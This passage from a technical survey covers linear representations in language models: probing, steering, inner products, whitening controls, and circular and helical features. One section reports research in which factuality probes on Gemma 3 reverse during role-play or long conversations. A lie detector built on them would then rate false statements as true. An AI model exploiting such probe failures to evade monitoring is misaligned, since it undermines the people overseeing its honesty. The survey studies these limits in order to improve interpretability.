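They also tested the new directions by intervening. In 1,000 positions, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A more complicated edit based on the non-linear probe left 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a stone reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Directions that were only correlated with the board state would be unlikely to change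 the network's predictions so precisely.

The Othello case also shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence for a non-linear encoding, because a closely related feature may be linear. The rules of Othello suggest only a few alternatives to test, but a concept such as honesty has many possible definitions, so researchers are more likely to miss the right one and also more likely to find one that fits by chance. They can guard against a chance fit by reporting how many definitions they tried and testing the final one on new data.

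Even the successful probes use only part of the activation. To choose between three states, a probe needs two independent directions per square, or at most 128 for the whole board. The activation has 512 dimensions, so at least 384 could contain anything, in any format, without affecting the probes' accuracy. Accurate probes therefore cannot show that the whole activation is a sum of feature vectors.

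The network probably doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves either. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore combine several methods.

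### Factual relations and training data

Facts in language models, such as which instrument a musician plays, are closer to word analogies. Instead of one offset per relation, Hernandez and colleagues looked for one linear map per relation:

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The matrix W records how much o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over a few examples. The many layers in between are not linear, so there is no guarantee that the same W and b will work for other musicians. For some relations they do. The map worked for over 80 per cent of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30 per cent of stars and their constellations.

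Merullo, Smith and colleagues linked this difference to the training data in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). For about two dozen relations, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training text of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. They scored each map by its "causality", which is how often using the map to edit the subject's activation made the model give another object from the same relation, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

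In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which had snapshots from different stages of training, it didn't matter when a relation reached the threshold.

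Merullo and colleagues did not alter the training data, so their result is a correlation. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently texts express them. Still, the link was strong enough that a statistical model fitted on OLMo could use the quality of the maps in GPT-J to estimate how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when it used the probabilities that the language model gave to correct answers.

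The constellations are an exception. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B answered 84 per cent of these questions correctly, while the map's causality was 44 per cent. The model can evidently retrieve some facts in a way that one linear map doesn't capture, so an inventory of linear relations would tend to miss rare knowledge that the model has.

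Editing can also fail when reading succeeds. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used such maps to derive a vector for each category in a hierarchy, such as "part of France". They read an item's category by taking dot products with these vectors. To edit it, they subtracted one vector and added another, aiming to make the model continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany". In Llama 3.1 8B, reading was correct for 52 to 93 per cent of items, depending on the domain, and editing worked for 35 to 67 per cent.

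The gap was largest in Qwen3 14B, where the researchers could read the category of 80 per cent of organisms but change only 12 per cent. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because they had kept only items that the model classified correctly when asked. The gap may have arisen because they used the same vector to read the category and to change it, although a feature's probe vector and representation vector can differ.

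### Adding and removing directions

Most steering experiments target broader behaviour, such as refusing requests or writing positively. The steering vector is usually the average activation for texts that show the behaviour minus the average for texts that do not. To remove a direction instead of adding it, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·r)r,

where r is the direction as a vector of length 1. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both interventions worked in the refusal experiment mentioned earlier, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues found a direction for stones that the last move had flipped. When they subtracted it, the errors against the board without the flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

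Removing one feature can damage others. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "French" had the vector (1, 0) and "about dogs" had (0.6, 0.8). Removing the dog direction turns the French vector into (0.64, −0.48), so a probe along (1, 0) would give 0.64 instead of 1 for a fully French text. Overlaps between unrelated concepts are probably much smaller in a real model. But if refusal overlapped strongly with, say, a feature for danger, removing one would weaken the other, and we couldn't tell from the experiment alone which of them had changed the output.

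A change in output is not strong evidence of linear encoding by itself. If we nudge an activation h by a small multiple α of any vector v, calculus gives

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α ∇f(h)·v

for any smooth output f, however the model encodes its features. The real test is whether the same vector has the same effect across many texts and at large strengths. Steering often fails this test, and researchers have proposed at least three explanations.

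*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, studies steering vectors on 36 datasets of behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A vector worked more reliably when the differences between its training examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a single linear direction approximates poorly. He also compared seven types of prompt for collecting the examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well, so it is hard to call any one of them the model's direction for that behaviour.

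Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that concepts are linear and attribute steering's unpredictable effect on individual texts to overlap between concepts. Suppose the ideal change for one text is (2, 0), to which the target concept contributes (1, 0.5) and other concepts contribute (1, −0.5). Steering vectors are averages over many texts, so the actual vector might be (2, 0.3). The error, (0, 0.3), is towards the target concept and helps. Another text might have the same ideal change, but with (1, −0.5) from the target and (1, 0.5) from the others, so the same error works against the target. The ideal change alone doesn't determine which case applies, so the outcome for a single text is unpredictable even if every concept is perfectly linear. Gao and colleagues report results consistent with this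 account for 100 concepts in several models.

A third explanation is that the direction exists but doesn't point towards the intended words. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns it into a score for each possible next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used this technique to measure how often the correct answer had the highest score. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this accuracy predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77, but for concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the typical effect was below 0.01.

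This is a useful way to decide in advance which concepts to steer, but the strong correlation is less surprising because Billa measured success by the probability of a particular next word, and the logit lens measures how well activations line up with the scores for next words. The correlation might not hold for behaviours that unfold over a whole answer, such as refusal. Steering worked for only 9 of 23 concepts in the largest Pythia model he tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

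Each of these three explanations can be true of some concepts, but only the first contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. A concept may therefore still be linear even if its steering vector fails.

### Middle layers and the last layer

The theory and the experiments also disagree about where linear structure should be clearest. The main theoretical arguments use the formula for a model's output,

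probability of next word y ∝ exp(h·u_y),

where h is the activation after the last layer and u_y is a fixed vector for the word y. Dot products alone determine the word scores at this point. If we add a vector v to h, the score of "queen" relative to "king" changes by v·(u_queen − u_king), whatever the text. This makes it natural for concepts that distinguish between next words to be linear there. But the formula does not apply to earlier layers, whose output passes through further non-linear steps, so the proofs don't cover them.

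Most experiments find the clearest linear directions before the final layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives several examples. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. For dates and geographical locations, the accuracy of linear probes stops improving about halfway through the model. A study of six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Most of the non-linear representations in the survey, however, come from the last layer.

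Billa's experiments with factual answers show the opposite pattern. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. At layer 15, a small non-linear network recovered more than 70 per cent of the answers in each of five groups of questions, while the logit lens recovered none. Billa interprets this as non-linear encoding, but the logit lens is only one linear readout, and a different one might have recovered the answers.

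Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the concepts studied. The theory and Billa's measure both concern the next word, which a model has to settle by its last layer. Sentiment and truthfulness are properties of a longer text that influence many later words. A vector for such a property may work best in the middle layers, where the model has already identified the property and still has several layers left to turn it into word choices. This would explain why the best layer varies, but not why middle layers should encode such properties linearly, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the proofs about the last layer cannot justify using linear methods in the middle layers.

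### Directions that reverse during a conversation

What a direction represents can also change within a single text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to classify answers as factual or non-factual. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by either "yes" or "no", and the probes classified each answer from the activation at that word. On new questions with no preceding conversation, the probes separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly.

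Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with false answers. After this, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. One explanation is that the factuality probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. To rule this out, they trained new probes on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that only a direction that tracked the truth in both settings would succeed.

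The improved probes also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue drifted into claims about the spiritual power of chakras. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. When the model played both sides of that argument, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model changed roles.

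Replaying a conversation scripted by another model was enough to cause the reversals. Stories openly presented as science fiction had much weaker effects. Model size also seemed to matter. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version barely changed.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" with no preceding conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on the relevant questions stayed roughly the same. So a vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they steered at a different point in the text from where they had read factuality,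 so these interventions don't establish what the factuality direction itself does.

The reversals are a serious problem for safety, because a lie detector built on the original probe would classify false statements as true in exactly the conversations where the model had started to make them. Their implications for the linear representation hypothesis are less clear. In Othello, a direction for "mine" also appears to reverse after every move if we read it as "black". The factuality direction might similarly track something like "what the character I am playing would say", which fits the role-play explanation that Lampinen and colleagues favour. To establish this, researchers would have to define that feature in advance and show that one direction tracks it across new conversations.

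## Measuring whether concept vectors are orthogonal

Probing and steering experiments mostly study one concept at a time. A further claim is that unrelated concepts, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, have orthogonal vectors, so that changing one concept does not affect the other. Testing this claim requires measuring the angles between concept vectors, but these angles depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour does not determine.

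### Concepts defined by word pairs

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a way to make this choice for the last layer. They start from the earlier last-layer formula, where the score of a word y is h·u_y, the dot product of the final activation h and the word's vector u_y. They define a concept as anything one can change in the output while leaving the rest alone. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman").

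Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English to French" and "English to Russian" are not separable, because they cannot vary independently.

A concept is linear in this account if the offsets of all its pairs point in the same direction. That direction then works as a probe, because h·(u_queen − u_king) is the log odds of "queen" against "king". A steering vector must instead have a positive dot product with the concept's own offsets and a zero dot product with those of every separable concept. The two vectors can therefore differ, like the probe and representation vectors discussed earlier.

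The definition leaves out many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such word pairs and that a single pair can express several concepts. Lee and colleagues add that the approach does not extend naturally to features such as "about the Golden Gate Bridge".

### An inner product computed from the vocabulary

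An inner product is a generalised dot product,

⟨u, v⟩ = u·(Mv),

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix. Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, so the answer depends on M.

In a two-dimensional example with a vocabulary of four words, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0.6, 0.8) and "reine" at (1.6, 0.8). The offset for "female" is (1, 0) in both languages, and the offset for "French" is (0.6, 0.8) for both sexes. The two offsets have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

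Now replace every word vector (x, y) with (x − 0.75y, 1.25y). The offsets become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. If we also replace every activation (p, q) with (p, 0.6p + 0.8q), no word's score changes. The activation (1, 2), for example, gave "roi" a score of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. It becomes (1, 2.2), "roi" becomes (0, 1), and the score is still 2.2. We could equally keep the old vectors and measure them with

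⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − 0.75(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) + 2.125u₂v₂,

which gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for the two offsets.

More generally, in any number of dimensions, we can replace u with Au and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh for any invertible matrix A without changing the output probabilities. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that training does not single out an inner product.

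They choose one by requiring causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. To compute it, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one suitable choice is

M = Cov⁻¹,

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together. (The assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.) In the four-word example, this gives the inner product above multiplied by four. The same matrix also converts a concept's offset into its steering vector.

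This inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening subtracts the average vector and multiplies by Cov^(−1/2), which gives the word vectors the same spread in every direction. Later work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on this change of coordinates.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy test, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. They left out each pair in turn and checked whether its offset pointed the same way as the average offset of the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the left-out offsets aligned with this average much better than the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception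 was the relation between a thing and its parts ("bus" and "seats").

Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the new inner product, and many of the exceptions made sense. Concepts about verb forms overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with three of the four language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

This comparison had no random baseline, even though unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. But the new inner product reduced the overlaps between word frequency and other concepts, and it revealed an overlap between "English to French" and "French to German", which share a language. In Gemma-2B, only the new inner product captured such relationships.

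For any 27 linearly independent vectors, some inner product makes them all exactly orthogonal, as in the two-dimensional example. The result is therefore informative only because Park and colleagues computed the covariance from the whole vocabulary instead of fitting an inner product to their 27 concepts.

They also steered the model on prompts such as "Long live the". Adding the vector for "female" raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". However, the effect of such an edit at the last layer depends only on the added vector's dot products with word offsets, so the experiment measures the same near-orthogonality again and adds little independent evidence.

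### Categories and hierarchies

A feature such as "is an animal" has no natural opposite, so it has no counterfactual pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the account to such features in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They require that adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to one another. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the vector, since otherwise adding it would favour some of them. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero.

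The requirement also has a consequence for hierarchies. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of mammals against other animals, which is what the difference between the mammal and animal vectors controls. So the two must be orthogonal:

a_animal · (a_mammal − a_animal) = 0.

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The mammal vector is the animal vector plus an orthogonal part, (0, 1), but the mammal and animal vectors are far from orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.89.

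Park and colleagues also prove that if a model can freely set the probabilities of several alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, the vectors for those alternatives form a simplex. The simplex is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four.

They tested these predictions on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. After whitening, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the vector from parent to child was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

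In a steering test, adding the "plant to animal" vector raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1. It changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by more than three, so the prediction that the reptile-mammal odds would stay the same holds on average but not for every word pair.

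### Random categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should have no such structure. They made five groups of roughly 100 random objects each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These groups showed the same orthogonality as the animals, and their vectors also formed a simplex. The animal categories gave the same pictures when they replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

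They also tested emotions, and found that words for joy scattered around zero along the sadness direction. They had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. This control is less damaging, because under the theory every word outside a category should have a value of zero, so "bliss" should score zero for sadness just as "toaster" does.

The result for simplices means that finding one provides little evidence. Three vectors form a simplex unless their endpoints lie on a line, and four do so unless their endpoints lie in a plane, so random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. A simplex with equal sides would be more distinctive, but neural collapse could also produce it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which training a network to classify inputs moves its categories towards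 the corners of a simplex, and cites work that extends the idea to language models.

### How whitening makes vectors nearly orthogonal

Golechha and colleagues attribute the orthogonality to whitening in a space with many dimensions. This works as follows:

1. Before whitening, word vectors may vary much more along some directions than others. Two words with large components along one of these directions then have a large positive or negative cosine.
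2. Whitening divides the component along each direction by its standard deviation, so that no direction dominates.
3. Each of the d dimensions now has a variance of 1, so the average squared length of a word vector is d. The average squared dot product of two randomly chosen words is also d, because it equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix, which is now the identity.
4. A typical dot product is therefore about √d. If the vectors have similar lengths, dividing by d gives a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B.

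Random directions give the same value, and it holds regardless of which word vectors the model has learned. Near-orthogonality between typical whitened words is therefore not evidence about what the model learned.

The orthogonality between parent and child has an additional cause, which is that the child's words also belong to the parent. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, whitening makes any six independent word vectors exactly orthogonal. Now invent a category, "blegg", for the letters a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", for a alone. Use the average of the members as each category's vector, and let each letter's vector have length 1. Then

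blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3,

so blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0. The invented hierarchy obeys the theorem perfectly. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members, for which this relation fails, but the category vectors in the WordNet study are closer to averages.)

### The original study's controls

Park and colleagues give essentially the same explanation in an appendix, and the published version of their study includes controls for it. They shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". This makes every category a random group of vectors but keeps its size and place in the hierarchy. The child-minus-parent vectors were still orthogonal to the parents, so orthogonality in this test was not evidence that the vectors captured meaning.

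They also replaced each parent with a random category and found cosines far from zero. This result is less informative than it appears, because subtracting almost any unrelated vector would give a strongly negative cosine. For example, if the child's vector c and the random category's vector r are orthogonal and of equal length, then (c − r)·r = −‖r‖² and the cosine is −0.71.

In a better control, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, roughly nine times the typical size for random directions, but stayed near zero with the real vectors.

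We can reproduce the −0.2 by treating the shuffled words as orthogonal vectors of equal length and each category as the average of its sampled words. The parent's sample contains only about 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample, which lowers the dot product between the two averages by 30 per cent but leaves the parent's squared length unchanged. For a parent two to three times the size of the child, the cosine is between −0.24 and −0.19. In the trained model, the missing words resemble the remaining ones, so leaving them out has little effect.

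This control therefore largely tests whether a category's direction generalises to words not used to estimate it. Park and colleagues also tested this directly, by fitting each vector on 70 per cent of a category's words and measuring the other 30 per cent. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 for most categories, and close to 0 with shuffled vectors. This is stronger evidence for linear category features than orthogonality is, because random categories fail the test. The near-zero cosines add the narrower finding that mammals are on average neither more nor less "animal" than other animals.

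Orthogonality is therefore informative only if researchers fix the inner product without reference to the concepts they are testing, and if real concepts give a different result from random ones put through the same procedure. The comparison of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 met only the first condition, while the WordNet study met both once it used separate samples.

### Angles that depend on coordinates

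Even when a result beats a random control, the angle may reflect the chosen coordinates rather than the model. Yao and colleagues make this point using group actions, which describe the changes that leave an object essentially the same. Suppose every activation h becomes Ah, of which the earlier change of units is a special case. An offset v then becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into offsets that works consistently under all such changes is one that turns every probe into zero. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore requires choosing an inner product first.

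They sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that preserve them:

| Property | Largest set of changes that preserves it |
|---|---|
| Parallel offsets, linear readability, number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | All invertible linear changes |
| Cosines, orthogonality, nearest neighbours | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| Lengths, distances, reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Rotations and reflections |

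How freely we can change the angles between vectors without changing the model's output depends on where the vectors are in the model. In attention, which lets a model retrieve information from other tokens, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the match between two tokens depends on the dot product of one's query with the other's key. In the simplest version of attention, doubling the first entry of every key and halving the first entry of every query would leave the output the same but change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens with similar keys, could then discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This change doesn't affect the main activations between layers, so it doesn't rule out measuring angles there.

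One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles between concept vectors are real facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but argue that researchers must show that the angles are stable across training runs before generalising from them. Training may also favour some coordinates even though the output does not require them. Park and colleagues suggest this as a reason the ordinary dot product worked so well in LLaMA-2.

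Whitening has an advantage here. If every word vector u becomes Au, the covariance matrix becomes A Cov Aᵀ, and for any two offsets v and w

(Av)·(A Cov Aᵀ)⁻¹(Aw) = v·Cov⁻¹w.

Whitened cosines therefore stay the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the output, whereas ordinary cosines can change. Whitened cosines still depend on the vocabulary, because the covariance counts every token equally, however rare it is. Their stability also doesn't make an angle meaningful, since the cosines between nonsense categories are just as stable.

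### Overlap between related concepts

The more convincing geometric evidence comes from vectors that are not orthogonal. In Gemma-2B, categories with the same parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", had similar vectors, and the pattern of similarities across the noun hierarchy matched distances in WordNet. Shuffling removed the similarity between these sibling categories, but parents and children stayed similar because they still shared words. Whitening cannot explain why related categories in particular have similar vectors, because it makes the typical pair of words nearly orthogonal.

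For such features, the earlier estimates of interference are too low because they assumed random directions. Park and colleagues note that these features may also be hard for sparse autoencoders to separate. They propose using "animal" and the differences from it, such as "mammal" minus "animal", as the basic vectors instead.

All of these measurements come from the last layer, where the covariance matrix can be computed from the model's word vectors. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem. Researchers could whiten the activations there, but the result would depend on which texts they collected, and it would need its own random controls.

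## Concepts encoded as circles, curves or magnitudes

A single feature that a model doesn't encode as a direction is enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Since 2024, researchers have reported several candidates, including circular representations of the days of the week and a small network that uses a vector's length to encode a symbol's position. How strongly each case counts against the hypothesis depends on how "linear" is defined.

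### Features that need two dimensions

A feature can occupy two dimensions without being a counterexample. Latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but they are simply two ordinary features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways:

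- The feature is separable, which means that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are the paper's example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent features or show it to be a mixture, in which some of the probability lies on a lower-dimensional set such as a line. One example is the set of points (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, with every angle θ equally likely. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. The circle is not a mixture because any straight line contains at most two of its points, which have zero probability. By contrast, four equally likely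 points at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) also lie on a circle but form a reducible feature. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the corners of an upright square, whose two coordinates are independent yes-or-no features.

Taken literally, the definition also excludes seven exact points for the days of the week. A line through Monday and Tuesday misses the other five, which makes the set a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. One index is the least information the two coordinates share across all rotations, and the other is the largest fraction of points in a narrow band around a line. For the days in GPT-2, the two indices were 0.95 bits and 0.475. Typical groups of features looked more reducible on both measures.

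### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features without choosing them in advance. The sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many latents, each covering a short arc, over using two latents that span its plane, because both of those would have to be active for almost every point. Latents for neighbouring arcs have similar vectors, so the researchers grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

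In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

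To edit the activation at the word "Monday", the researchers first fitted a linear map from its five principal components (the directions along which the activations varied most) to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

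Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping the five components alone. This comparison is biased towards the circle, because the component swap left the rest of the activation in place, including any traces of the original day. The fitted map is not strong evidence of a circle either, because a linear map with five coordinates to combine can place seven unrelated points roughly on a circle in any order.

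Two further tests are more convincing. In the first, the researchers edited layer 8 of Mistral using the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found there without any information about the order of the days. This put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.0 points in the model's scores, nearly as much as the 2.6 points for the fitted circle. Two layers earlier, the same plane gave a lead of 2.3 points, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave none. In the second test, the researchers moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

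### Numbers and character counts on curves

Angles are useful for addition. If a full turn stands for ten, then 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum, 432 degrees, is the same angle as 72, which stands for 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B use a version of this method. They modelled the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a weighted sum of nine vectors, with the coefficients

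a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line plus one circle gives a helix, and this "generalised helix" combines one line with four periodic parts. It is only partly a counterexample to the claim that concepts are linear directions, because two of its parts fit that claim. The coefficient a is a magnitude along one direction, and for whole numbers the part with period 2 is always +1 or −1, which makes it an ordinary direction separating even numbers from odd ones.

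To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. They compared this with the real activation for that number and with its first nine principal components:

| Problem | Real activation | Nine components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
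| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits any data. But the helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, which suggests that GPT-J encodes something about numbers that the helix does not capture. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

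Models do a different kind of counting when they continue text with a fixed line width and have to predict where the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an explained variance of 0.985, even though the count does not lie along one direction. A curve or surface traced out as a feature's value changes is called a feature manifold.

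A helix shows how both results can be true. If the activation for count t is (cos t, sin t, t), a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers t exactly. Accurate linear probes therefore cannot rule out curvature.

A suitable curve lets a dot product single out a count such as "about 40 characters", because the dot product with the curve's own point at 40 is largest near 40. Along a straight line, the dot product with any fixed vector can only rise or fall steadily with the count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that use this property of curves. The heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the dot product is largest when a certain number of characters remain.

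The curve also affects the model's output. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed where Claude broke the line. In a learned dictionary of 10 million features, ten features, with two or three active at a time, reproduced the whole curve closely. A list of those ten would describe the activations well but would not show that they all track one quantity. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features, each peaking at a certain position in the line, in openly available models.

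### Positions stored as magnitudes

Circles and helices still encode information in direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a network that uses length instead. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and repeat them. GRUs are an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores its memory in a single vector.

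A linear solution would give each position its own subspace, which takes up to 30 × 9 = 270 different directions. The smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions. They used one vector per symbol and scaled it according to position. For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let the scales for three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

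The largest part identifies the first symbol. After producing that symbol, the network subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second symbol's contribution as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.

They tested each explanation by using it to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly:

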